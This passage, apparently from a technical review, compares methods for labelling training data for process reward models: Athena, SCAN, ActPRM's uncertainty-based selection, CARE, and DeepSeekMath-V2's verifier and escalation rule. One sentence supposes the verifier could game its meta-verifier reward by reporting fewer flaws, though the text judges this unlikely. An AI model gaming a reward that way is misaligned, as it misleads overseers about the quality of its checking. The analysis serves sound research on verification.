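Other teams have tried to clean up rollout labels without a separate judge. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relies on weak and strong completers erring in opposite directions. It labels every step twice, once with rollouts from a weak completer and once with rollouts from a strong one, and keeps only the steps where the two labels match.

One of their examples is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. The weak completer continues from there and gets a fraction. The strong completer finds that the numbers being squared would not be whole, switches to 19 × 7 and reaches the right answer, 205. Its success labels the faulty step "correct", while the weak completer's failure labels it "wrong", so the program drops the step because the labels conflict.

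*Athena* is unusual in checking the filter against human labels. On 50 problems from PRM800K, the weak completer's labels were 78.2 percent accurate and the strong one's 83.4 percent. Accuracy rose to 94.1 percent where the two agreed. The formula above predicts 94.7 percent for fully independent errors, so the two completers seem to have shared few errors beyond those expected by chance, with an implied correlation of about 0.03.

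That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true accuracy after filtering were 92 percent, the correlation would be about 0.15, and at 90 percent it would be 0.27. The pair was also chosen to err in opposite directions, which ought to push the correlation below zero. It came out slightly above zero, which suggests that the completers share some errors. Both methods rely on rollouts and neither checks the step itself, so a completer of any strength will miss a false remark that has no effect on the final answer.

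The resulting PRM, which also handles problems with images, did well after training on about 5,000 filtered samples. Wang and colleagues compare these with some 300,000 ordinary rollout-labelled samples and report that the filtered set took one forty-fifth of the GPU hours to produce. The PRM's results are not due to the filter alone, because they also started from a model trained on 600,000 solutions marked right or wrong, and repeated the scarce examples of wrong steps during training. The savings are in computation and do not involve any labeller's time.

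*SCAN*, which corrects soft labels for the completer's ability, uses a single completer and keeps every solution it labels. It filters the problems before labelling. Ding and colleagues have a small 1.5-billion-parameter model solve each of 7,500 problems 64 or 128 times to measure its success rate on each. They then keep only the problems it usually solves, because rollout labels are most reliable there.

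Solutions with wrong answers get eight rollouts per step. Since the rollouts tend to place the error slightly too late, the two steps before the supposed first error get corrected soft labels, and all earlier steps get hard ones. This worked better than using only hard labels or only soft labels. Solutions with right answers get no rollouts and enter the training set as error-free, because checking them would take too much compute and most of them are sound on problems this easy for the model.

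The PRM trained on 101,000 of these solutions scored 56.8 on ProcessBench. Adding 97,000 more, labelled with two larger models, raised the score to 59.1. Ding and colleagues present this as surpassing human annotation, since the human-labelled PRM800K gives 56.5. The claim looks weaker when the score is broken down by subset. The larger *SCAN* set scores higher than PRM800K on grade-school and high-school problems, but it is level on Omni-MATH and behind on OlympiadBench, at 45.9 to 50.7. The PRM trained on it also accepts only 48 percent of correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87 percent for the one trained on PRM800K. This makes it a poor substitute for a PRM trained on human labels on Olympiad problems, where *SCAN*'s selection would lead one to expect weakness.

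Xie and colleagues do use a judge, but for a narrower task than finding errors in the solution. It checks whether any of the continuations that reached the right answer did so by explicitly correcting the step under review, and those continuations are then counted as failures. In tests on PRM800K's human labels, this raised the accuracy of the rollout labels by about four points on average, to between 67 and 71 percent. The gain is modest, perhaps because many repairs are silent, like those in the pencil problem, and leave no explicit correction for a judge to find.

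They use the PRM itself to correct the remaining noise in the labels. After a first round of training, the program compares the PRM's score for each step with the label. Where the two differ by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on plain rollout labels scored 30.4. The judge's corrections raised this to 44.3, and the repeated relabelling raised it to 57.4.

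The justification for the relabelling is weaker than the results. Xie and colleagues argue that the judge's corrections leave so little noise that a strong disagreement between the PRM and a label is more likely to mean a bad label than a bad prediction. By their own measurements, about three labels in ten are still wrong at that stage. The procedure evidently helps on average, but it cannot detect errors that the labels and the PRM share, and each round reinforces them. As with *SCAN*, the average hides a weakness on hard problems. The final PRM scored 44.1 on OlympiadBench, more than six points below the PRM trained on PRM800K.

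### Do different models make different mistakes?

The value of any agreement filter depends on how correlated its sources' errors are. Several studies from 2026 measured error correlation and give a range of plausible values, but none measured it between rollouts and a judge on step labels, which is the correlation that matters for Qwen's design.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had models solve the same problems separately and compared their mistakes. The error correlation was 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between models of the same family, and 0.47 between models from different companies. With the error rates used above, a correlation of 0.47 would leave 9 percent of the agreed labels wrong, hardly better than the 10 percent from using the better method alone.

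The first of these figures counts against a variant of the filter that needs less compute. *FAPO* (2025) has one model label each solution three times and keeps the solution only if all three attempts put the errors at exactly the same steps. This removes inconsistent labels but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

Liu is nonetheless optimistic about agreement. When four models gave the same answer to a question from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the answer was right 99.5 percent of the time. Models that were wrong usually gave different wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9 percent of the time. There the models tended to follow the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

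Much of this optimism does not carry over to step labels. Liu's formula for unanimous error multiplies the chance that all the models err by the chance that they all give the same wrong answer. The second chance is small for numerical answers, which can be wrong in countless ways, but it is 1 for step labels, because a label can be wrong in only one way. Multiple-choice tests fall between these two cases, and models already agree on wrong answers there. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, all four models agreed on the same wrong option 14 percent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen models did worse than the best single model.

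Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. A standard formula converts *n* judges with an average error correlation ρ into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For two labellers with a correlation of 0.33, this gives 1.5 effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt with an average correlation of 0.36, which were worth about 2.6 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar ceiling for nine judges deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the first five supplied 90 percent of the independence that all nine achieved. The two studies differ on whether a panel is worth having. In *SynthAVE* the panel beat every single judge, but the panel of nine at most matched its best judge, to within 0.2 points, and did clearly worse on two of three datasets.

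Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different companies reduces shared errors. They had 15 open models accept or reject short factual claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activations as well as their written answers. In one version of the activation test, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. In another version, that share rose slightly.

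This follows from the formula for *j*, in which part of the overlap between two sets of errors depends only on the error rates, so lowering the correlation does not reduce it. In the example with error rates of 20 and 10 percent, cutting the correlation from 0.33 to 0.23 reduces the share of wrong labels among those agreed from 7.3 to 6.0 percent. Replacing the worse method with one that errs on 10 percent of the steps, at the old correlation, reduces it to 4.5 percent. A developer choosing between a more accurate second labeller and one whose errors are less correlated with the first's should usually take the more accurate one.

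Qwen's filter pairs two different procedures, not just two models, but their errors may still not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of automatic grader, and found that the two types made correlated errors. The judges repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident mistakes. The study could not determine why, and according to the paper, some of the "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

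The closest parallel to locating a first error comes from software agents. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used four OpenAI models as judges to identify the step where an agent's run went wrong. They agreed on the exact step in only 8 of 70 runs. One group of judges tended to place the failure early, while the other placed it late or named no step. Agreement within a group is weak evidence because its members share the same tendency. Requiring an exact match across the groups would be more trustworthy but would discard nearly all the runs.

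Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to catch some shared errors without human labels. They give the models each claim and its opposite, for instance that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, they have certainly made a mistake together, and nobody needs to know which claim is true. For step labels, a developer could ask two judges whether 36 − 6 equals 32 and, separately, whether it does not. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and consistently reject the true one. Models trained to be consistent make mostly this kind of error, so a low count of contradictions is little evidence that shared errors are rare. To find those errors, a person has to check labels that the models agree on, as VersaPRM did with a random sample.

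## ActPRM: paying for labels only where the model is uncertain

Qwen's filter labels every solution and then discards more than half of them. ActPRM, which Duan and colleagues published in April 2025, selects solutions before labelling them. A partly trained PRM evaluates each unlabelled solution, and only the solutions it is uncertain about go to the labeller. This approach, called active selection, uses the labelling budget on the items expected to improve the PRM most.

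QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, labelled the training data, with no human labelling. The survey of process reward models by Zheng and colleagues wrongly describes ActPRM as querying human annotators when automatic signals are uncertain. The method's published savings are all in computation, not expert time.

### How the rule selects a solution

ActPRM starts from a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and attaches many small scoring heads to it. The heads share the model's internal representation of a step, and each outputs a probability that the step is correct. To keep the heads from becoming copies of one another, ActPRM starts them from different random values and penalises each for moving far from its starting point.

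Training works through the unlabelled solutions in batches:

1. All the heads score every step of each solution in the batch.
2. A program computes the mean and standard deviation of the heads' scores for each step.
3. The first step with a mean below 0.5 is the PRM's predicted first error. The program ignores the steps after it.
4. The program selects the solution if any remaining step has a confidence below 0.95 or a standard deviation above 0.005.
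5. QwQ-32B labels the selected solutions up to the first error.
6. The PRM trains on those labels and skips the rest of the batch.

Confidence is the larger of the mean and one minus the mean, so a step scored 0.03 counts as just as certain as one scored 0.97. With μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation, a step is uncertain if

max(μ, 1 − μ) < 0.95 or σ > 0.005

Suppose the PRM reads the earlier pencil solution and gives it these invented scores:

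| Step | Mean | Confidence | Deviation | Uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.001 | No |
| 36 − 6 = 32 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.008 | Yes, the heads disagree |
| 32 ÷ 2 = 16 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.004 | Yes, confidence is low |

Either of the last two steps is enough to send the solution to QwQ. If the PRM had used only its mean score, it would have accepted the faulty subtraction and placed the error one step too late, which QwQ's label would correct.

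If the subtraction had a mean of 0.02 and a deviation of 0.001, the PRM would confidently classify it as wrong, the division would no longer count, and the program would skip the solution. That saves a label that would have improved the PRM little. But if the subtraction and the division both had a mean of 0.99 and a deviation of 0.001, the PRM would classify a wrong solution as correct, and the program would skip that too.

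ActPRM's selection rule needs no answer key, so it can catch errors that OpenAI's selection for PRM800K left out. It can send the labeller a solution that has the right answer but contains a doubtful step, or a correct step that the PRM rejects with low confidence.

### Tests against random selection

The first test used 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, each with one model-written solution. QwQ labelled all of them so the researchers could compare selective with full labelling. A PRM trained on every label reached an average ProcessBench F1 of 0.673. ActPRM matched that with half the labels, when it was 3.3 points ahead of random selection. After going through the whole pool, it had used 62.5 percent of the labels and scored 0.680.

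Duan and colleagues chose the two thresholds by comparing the ProcessBench scores of twelve combinations, so the best score is slightly inflated. But most of the other combinations also beat random selection, so the advantage is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of thresholds.

Dropping either half of the rule lowered the score. The paper calls low confidence "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning ambiguity in the data, and disagreement between heads "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning gaps in the model's knowledge. The first term is imprecise, because a mean score near 0.5 can come from gaps in the model's knowledge as easily as from an ambiguous step. When the researchers used disagreement alone, results improved as they added heads and levelled off at about 32.

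For the large run, two Qwen models generated 1,061,763 solutions, and the PRM from the first test selected 563,030 of them (53 percent) for QwQ to label. After further training on these labels, ActPRM scored 0.750 on ProcessBench, compared with 0.735 for Qwen's released PRM of the same size. The lead came mainly from harder problems. ActPRM scored 0.714 against 0.675 on OlympiadBench but was slightly behind on grade-school problems. The two models tied on PRMBench, a test made by planting errors in correct steps.

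That comparison is weak evidence about the selection rule, because the labeller and the problems also differed. In a more informative, matched test, the researchers took 256,000 solutions at random from the selected set and another 256,000 from the whole pool, had QwQ label both, and trained the same starting PRM on each. The selected solutions gave consistently better ProcessBench scores. The test probably understates the effect of selection, since the rule would have selected about half of the random set anyway.

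Training loss, which measures how badly the PRM's predictions fit the labels, was about 0.05 higher on the selected solutions. Duan and colleagues take this as a sign that these solutions were harder and more informative. But wrong labels would also raise the loss, and QwQ presumably makes more mistakes on hard solutions. Nobody trained a PRM on labels for the whole pool of a million, so the effect of skipping 47 percent of it is unknown.

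Active selection also explains only part of ActPRM's large lead over PRMs trained on human labels. A PRM trained on the 100,000 NuminaMath solutions without selection scored 0.673, compared with 0.575 for one trained on PRM800K. The paper attributes this gap to the greater variety of problems in NuminaMath. That may be the reason, but the two datasets also differ in their labellers and in the models that wrote the solutions.

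### Where the token savings come from

Duan and colleagues estimate that labelling for ActPRM took 20 percent as many generated tokens as for UniversalPRM, a rival whose judge reviewed each solution under four different prompts, and 6 percent as many as for Qwen's PRM. They assume that a judge writes about 1,920 tokens per solution. For rollouts, they assume eight continuations from each of 8.8 steps, with an average length of about 313 tokens. Their formulas give these totals:

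| Labelling procedure | Solutions labelled | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ActPRM, both runs | 624,000 | 1.2 billion |
| ActPRM's pools with every solution labelled | 1,162,000 | 2.2 billion |
| UniversalPRM | 690,000 | 5.3 billion |
| Qwen's consensus filter | 860,000 | 20.7 billion |

The second row is not in the paper, but it separates two sources of savings. Labelling everything with one QwQ review per solution would already have cost only 11 percent as much as Qwen's procedure, because it needs no rollouts. Active selection then cut the 11 percent to 6. The comparison with UniversalPRM works in a similar way: dropping the extra prompts accounts for more of the saving than selection does. (The formulas also put ActPRM at 23 percent of UniversalPRM's cost, a little above the published figure.)

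Token counts are a rough measure of compute, since a token from a small model counts the same as one from a large model. They also leave out the work of scoring every solution to decide whether to label it. Scoring takes little compute because it requires no written review, but the PRM must process the whole pool.

### What would change with an expert as labeller

No panel of experts could review half a million solutions, as QwQ can. The developers would have to rank the pool by uncertainty and send the experts only the few thousand most uncertain solutions, perhaps half a percent of the pool. ActPRM's thresholds remove the half of the pool that looks least useful, which is easier because it doesn't require ranking the most uncertain solutions accurately.

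Many of the top-ranked solutions could also waste an expert's time. A garbled argument or an ambiguous problem can keep the PRM uncertain however many labels it is trained on, and experts may disagree about it too, as they often did when labelling ProcessBench. Ranking by disagreement between heads should help a little, because that disagreement is meant to capture what the PRM could still learn.

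The time needed to label each item would vary more than it does with QwQ. Solutions the model is uncertain about, like the convincing ones in PRM800K, are probably slow to grade, so halving the number of labels would save less than half the hours.

Uncertain solutions are also likely to be longer, because one uncertain step is enough to select a solution. If each step independently had an 8 percent chance of being uncertain, the rule would select 34 percent of five-step solutions and 81 percent of twenty-step solutions. It would select 52 percent of solutions of average length, which is close to the share in the large run. PRM800K's selection, by contrast, was probably biased towards short solutions.

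Under the same assumption, only about one step in twelve is uncertain, so it would make sense to ask experts to grade only the uncertain steps. They would still have to read the earlier steps for context. ActPRM doesn't need this refinement because QwQ reviews whole solutions cheaply.

Waiting time also matters. In the first test, the PRM's weights were updated after every batch and then used to select the next one. With expert labellers, training would have to pause for days after each batch, which is impractical. The large run suggests a practical alternative, because it used a fixed PRM to select everything at once and still beat random selection. PRM800K's ten rounds of labelling were a compromise between the two approaches.

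As with PRM800K, however, a selector that is not retrained keeps choosing the same kind of error. If the model is uncertain about 500 solutions because of one misapplied theorem, the selector sends all 500 for labeling. If an expert were doing the labeling, it would be worth grouping similar solutions first and sending a few from each group.

The main reason to pay for an expert is accuracy. As a judge, QwQ scored 0.816 on ProcessBench, which Duan and colleagues describe as an upper bound for PRMs trained on its labels. The bound is not strict, since Qwen's released PRM scored well above the judge that helped label its data. Still, QwQ's errors go into the training set, and its score falls from 0.871 on grade-school problems to 0.771 on Omni-MATH. It is probably less accurate on the solutions ActPRM selects than on the whole pool.

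Even so, sending an expert every solution the PRM is uncertain about would be wasteful, because QwQ can label many of them correctly. Expert time would be most useful on the solutions QwQ mislabels, and the PRM's uncertainty is only a rough guide to which those are.

### When the PRM is confidently wrong

The main objection to ActPRM is that it never requests a corrective label when the PRM is sure of a wrong judgement. Using many heads offers limited protection because they share one underlying model and train on the same labels, so they can easily make the same mistakes. The deviation test also becomes harder to trigger as scores approach 0 or 1. To produce the same deviation, the heads' outputs before conversion to probabilities must differ about five times as much at a mean probability of 0.99 as at 0.95.

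How serious this is depends on how often confident scores are wrong. A crude measure of how much the PRM learns from a label is the training loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the PRM gave to the true label. If the PRM scores a step at 0.7 and such steps are correct 70 percent of the time, the average loss is 0.61. If it scores a step at 0.99 and such steps are correct 99 percent of the time, the average loss is 0.06, so labelling the less certain step is the better use of money.

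But if steps scored at 0.99 are wrong 20 percent of the time, their average loss is 0.93. The PRM would then learn more from labels on these steps than from labels on the uncertain steps that the rule selects. This holds whenever the error rate of steps scored at 0.99 is above about 13 percent.

Duan and colleagues do not report how often the skipped solutions contained errors that the PRM had missed. They could have counted these, since QwQ had labelled the whole pool of 100,000. Full labelling included every correction from QwQ that ActPRM missed, but it produced a slightly lower score. This suggests that the missed corrections were either rare or not very useful on these problems. Errors that QwQ shared with the PRM would not show up in this comparison, because they would have stayed in the data either way.

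### How well uncertainty finds mistakes

*Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test with human step labels. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 1,152 steps from PRM800K, writing ten critiques of each. The researchers measured how split the resulting verdicts were, then checked whether the uncertain steps were the ones the judge got wrong.

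Uncertainty was moderately useful for finding the judge's mistakes. Given one step the judge got wrong and one it got right, the misjudged step had the higher uncertainty 68 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Some other measures were worse than guessing. The judge's own estimate of how likely its verdict was to be true picked out the misjudged step only 33 percent of the time.

A hypothetical review shows what 68 percent means for an expert's workload. The judge was wrong about 23 percent of the steps. If the uncertainty scores of its right and wrong verdicts follow two bell curves of equal width, reviewing the most uncertain fifth of the steps would find about 36 percent of its mistakes. Reviewing the most uncertain half would find about 70 percent and miss the rest, which have lower uncertainty scores.

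Ye and colleagues also separated the sources of uncertainty. Differences between critiques, which reflect gaps in the model's knowledge, identified mistakes almost as well as total uncertainty did. This is encouraging for active selection, because labels can fill those gaps but cannot settle a truly ambiguous step. ActPRM's heads measure uncertainty differently, on a model trained for the task, so they may do better than 68 percent, but nobody has published the equivalent figure.

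Overconfidence seems to be worst on unfamiliar problems. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared the scores of Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter PRM with how often models went on to reach the right answer. On MATH-500, the average gap was between 10 and 28 percentage points, depending on the model attempting the problems. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, it was between 24 and 51 points, and most of the error was overestimation.

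These gaps overstate the problem for step labels, because Park and colleagues measure whether the model eventually reaches the right answer, as rollouts do. A high score for a correct first step counts as overconfident if the model is too weak to finish the solution.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, remove part of this confusion by splitting the error in two. Let r be the PRM's score, q₁ the success rate of the model that produced the training labels, and q₂ that of the model now solving the problem. Then

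r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first bracket is the PRM's own error, and the second is the difference between the two models, which is zero when the same model fills both roles. In that case, the PRM's errors were centred near zero on problems like those in its training data, but were much larger on held-out geometry problems. Switching models therefore does not fully explain the trouble with unfamiliar problems, although this test also measured success rather than correctness.

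Recalibration can close much of the gap. Park and colleagues retrained the PRM's scoring layer using rollouts on 500 problems and brought the average gap on AIME below 10 points. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built a judge that gives a probability for each possible location of the first error, and found that about a hundred labels were enough to calibrate those probabilities. The judge scored 0.772 on ProcessBench, against 0.722 for Qwen's PRM in the same test. On problems that the solving model mostly failed, the judge was still overconfident about final answers, giving them a 28 percent chance of being correct on average when the true rate was 17 percent.

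A hundred expert labels is affordable, but calibration alone doesn't identify which steps an expert should check. It can show that 10 percent of the steps scored at 0.99 are wrong, but not which ones, because every step with that score gets the same correction.

Finding them requires a second signal that varies between steps with the same score. Qiao and colleagues train a small network to predict which members of an ensemble are reliable on a given partial solution, and they weight the members accordingly. ActPRM gives all its heads equal weight. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, replace the ensemble with one extra output, κ, which expresses how firmly the evidence supports the score μ. The uncertainty is then

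σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

A step scored at 0.8 has an uncertainty of 0.20 if κ is 3 and 0.04 if κ is 99. During training, a penalty lowers κ wherever the score disagrees with the rollouts, which directly targets confident errors. The penalty works only where the developers have rollouts to compare with. Li and colleagues use the resulting uncertainty estimates to save computation when choosing between answers, not to decide what to label.

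### Buying answers during reinforcement learning

An experiment in a neighbouring field, reinforcement learning on mathematics, shows what can happen when confident errors go uncorrected. The model answers each problem several times, and training reinforces the answers that match the known solution. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, supposed that a developer could afford known solutions for only 20 percent of the problems. For the other 80 percent, they used the most common of the model's eight answers in place of a known solution.

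On Qwen3 models of three sizes, they tested several ways of choosing the 20 percent. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of math problems.

| Problems chosen for a known solution | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Most varied answers (entropy) | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| Lowest probability for the model's own text | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| CARE, a learned predictor | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
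| All problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Both uncertainty measures did about as well as random choice. The pencil problem helps explain why. Suppose seven of the eight answers are 16 and one is 15. The vote picks 16, so training reinforces seven wrong answers and discourages the right one. Obtaining the true answer would reverse all eight signals. Now suppose the eight answers to another problem are scattered, with only two alike and none correct. There, the true answer would only cancel the mistaken reward for the pair. The scattered problem has higher entropy, but the true answer changes the training signal twice as much on the pencil problem, by the paper's own measure.

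Training on votes alone eventually collapsed. Accuracy rose at first, but then wrong votes taught the model to repeat its wrong answers, which made later votes worse. When Wang and colleagues removed the wrong votes, training stayed stable.

ActPRM avoids this loop because it discards the solutions it skips. Its confident errors go uncorrected, but it does not train on them as if they were correct. The random and uncertainty-based methods in this experiment all improved when the researchers likewise dropped the voted problems and trained only on the purchased answers. A pipeline that has experts label the uncertain steps and keeps the PRM's own labels for the rest would be closer to the version that collapsed.

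CARE's lead likewise comes partly from discarding data. One classifier predicts whether a vote is right, and CARE keeps only the votes rated most reliable. A second predicts how much the true answer would change the training signal, and CARE obtains true answers where the predicted change is largest and drops everything else. It even beat a version that chose which answers to obtain with perfect knowledge of their value, because that version still trained on all the remaining votes.

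Other comparisons suggest that the timing of selection matters. In *Learn More with Less* (2026), standard uncertainty measures did no better than random selection when the researchers chose 30 percent of the problems before reinforcement learning began. The measures beat random selection when the choice followed the model's current uncertainty during training. ActPRM's large run made all its choices in advance and still beat random selection, perhaps because its selector had already trained on about 60,000 labels for the same task.

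Random selection is also a strong competitor elsewhere. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested uncertainty-based selection in preference training and found random selection hard to beat. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) found that random sampling sometimes matched or beat choosing the most uncertain samples on materials data unlike the training set. ActPRM's result in its matched test is therefore better than it may look, but a team with different problems or a different labeller should run its own random control before relying on the rule.

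For expert labelling, the most useful idea in CARE is that purchased labels can train the selector as well as the model. Each expert label shows whether the PRM's confidence was justified, so a classifier trained on these labels could learn where that confidence tends to be misplaced. However, CARE never buys an answer for a problem whose vote it has rated reliable, so its first classifier gets no correction when that rating is wrong. Spending part of the budget on randomly chosen steps, including ones that look safe, would provide that correction.

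## DeepSeekMath-V2: sending unresolved proofs to mathematicians

Qwen's filter discards every solution on which its two methods disagree. For DeepSeekMath-V2, its November 2025 model for writing and checking proofs, the Chinese company DeepSeek instead designed a pipeline that can send a proof to a mathematical expert when automatic checks cannot settle it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest published rule for this step, called escalation.

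Each label scores a whole proof rather than a single step: 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound overall but it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap. The checking model, called the verifier, must identify in writing the flaws that justify any score below 1. These flaws show where a proof goes wrong, but nobody labels the remaining steps.

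Only people and judges can supply these labels, since most proofs have no final answer for rollouts to reach.

### How the experts' job changed

At first, the experts scored proofs from scratch. DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, and one of its models wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Experts scored a random sample of these proofs, and the team trained the verifier to describe any flaws in a proof and then score it. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

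1 − |s′ − s|

This reward depends only on the score. Suppose a model has to prove that if two positive whole numbers *a* and *b* have no common factor above 1, and *ab* is a perfect square, then *a* is a perfect square. It writes:

1. Since *ab* is a square, every prime appears an even number of times in its factorisation.
2. So every prime that divides *a* appears an even number of times in *a*.
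3. So *a* is a perfect square.

Step 2 holds only because a prime that divides *a* cannot also divide *b*, and the proof never mentions this. If an expert treats the gap as an omitted detail and gives the proof 0.5, a verifier that also gives 0.5 would earn the full reward, even if its objection is the false claim that step 1 fails for the prime 2.

Later evidence suggests this problem is common. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 proofs that experts had annotated. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3 percent of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1 percent for reasons that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

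To address this, DeepSeek also had experts grade the verifier's critiques. A critique gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if they are all real and the critique has no other faults, such as a score that does not fit the flaws. The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on these grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so the verifier would get no reward for the imaginary objection to step 1.

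After this change, the meta-verifier's average grade for the quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from the meta-verifier, and Shao and colleagues report no comparable grades from experts. The verifier could also have raised its grades by reporting fewer flaws, since the meta-verifier gives full marks to a critique that reports none. That probably did not happen on a large scale, because the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

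The experts' job changed again as the problems became harder and the errors subtler. Scoring new proofs from scratch took too long, so the team ran the verifier several times on each proof and had experts review the flaws it reported.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) had already used a simpler way of checking critiques to solve Olympiad problems. A review step deletes mistaken objections from the verifier's report, and the system accepts a solution only if it passes five separate checks. The paper gives no figures for how well the verifier works.

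### Why a named flaw is easier to check

To find a flaw, an expert has to examine every step and think about what the proof leaves out, but confirming a flaw that has already been named often means looking in only one place. For example, an expert told that step 2 ignores *b* only has to read step 2 and check whether another line fills the gap. To declare a proof correct, the expert has to be satisfied with all of it.

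The advantage is smaller when the objection concerns the whole argument. If the alleged flaw is a missing case, the expert may have to read the entire proof to check that the case isn't covered elsewhere. Shao and colleagues report from their labelling work that flaws are easier to review, but they do not measure this.

The best direct evidence comes from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen judges, all of whom had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of national selection for it, graded more than 5,000 model-written proofs. After several hundred proofs, the team began showing the judges summaries by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, that listed possible gaps but gave no verdict. The judges reported that the summaries made them considerably faster and more accurate.

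The list of possible gaps plausibly explains the improvement because it should help judges notice errors they would otherwise overlook. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of them, and most of their disagreements arose because one had overlooked an error.

Dekoninck and colleagues also checked whether the summaries biased the judges, and concluded that they did not, because the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts about as often after the summaries were introduced as before. But this would also occur if the summaries had changed very few grades, so it does not show that the summaries made the judges more accurate.

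A more controlled experiment suggests that reviewing critiques improves accuracy without saving time. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice school mathematics questions to 32 graduates. Some answered directly, some after reading two other people's solutions, and some after also reading two critiques of those solutions. Accuracy rose from 66 to 83 to 91 percent, while the average time per question went from 14.6 to 15.5 minutes.

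Part of that gain comes from pooling several people's work. A majority vote among people who answered directly, with the same total effort as the critique stage, reached 82 percent. Critiques also barely helped when a model wrote both the solutions and the critiques for harder questions. People were right 69 percent of the time with the solutions alone and 70 percent with the critiques added, a difference of one question in 64.

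Wen and colleagues' participants were not experts, and they chose answers rather than confirming flaws in proofs. Even so, a team that plans to have experts review critiques should measure how long the reviews take before assuming that this approach will save time.

### The labelling rule

DeepSeek then automated the review as well. The rule for labelling a new proof has five parts:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of the proof, each with a score.
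2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, a model makes *m* separate checks of whether the flaw is real. The analysis is valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported flaw survives the checks, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. In any other case, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

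DeepSeekMath-V2 does not report the values of *n*, *m* and *k*. As an illustration, the rule can be applied to the proof about squares with *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2.

Four of the eight analyses find nothing wrong and score the proof 1. Three identify the gap in step 2 and score it 0.5. Their checks confirm the gap five, four and three times, so all three analyses are valid. The last analysis scores the proof 0 and gives a counterexample in which *a* is 2 and *b* is 8, so *ab* is 16, which is a square, but *a* is not. The problem excludes this case because 2 and 8 are both even. Only one of the five checks accepts the counterexample, so this analysis is invalid.

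The lowest score is 0, but no valid analysis supports it. The proof cannot get 1 either, because a real flaw remains after the checks. Read literally, the rule leaves the proof unresolved, even though three valid analyses agree on 0.5. The proof would get 0.5 if the program removed invalid analyses before taking the lowest score, but the published rule does not include that step. By this point the models have written eight analyses and twenty checks about a three-line proof that an expert could settle in a minute or two.

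Other results for the same proof would lead to different outcomes:

| Results of the eight analyses | Label |
|---|---|
| Three valid at 0.5, five at 1 | 0.5 |
| One valid at 0.5, seven at 1 | None: discard or send to an expert |
| One invalid at 0, three valid at 0.5, four at 1 | None, on a literal reading |
| One invalid at 0, seven at 1 | 1 |
| Eight at 1 | 1 |

The last two rows give this proof the wrong label, and no expert sees it.

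### Flaws that no analysis reports

The rule protects well against false alarms. If a single check confirms an imaginary flaw 20 percent of the time, and the checks err independently, a majority of five will confirm it only 6 percent of the time. With *k* = 2, a second analysis giving the same score would also have to pass its checks.

Under this rule, the meta-verifier checks only the analyses that report a flaw, so it does not catch flaws that the analyses miss. Checking the other analyses would not help, because the meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that finds nothing wrong, even if the proof contains obvious errors.

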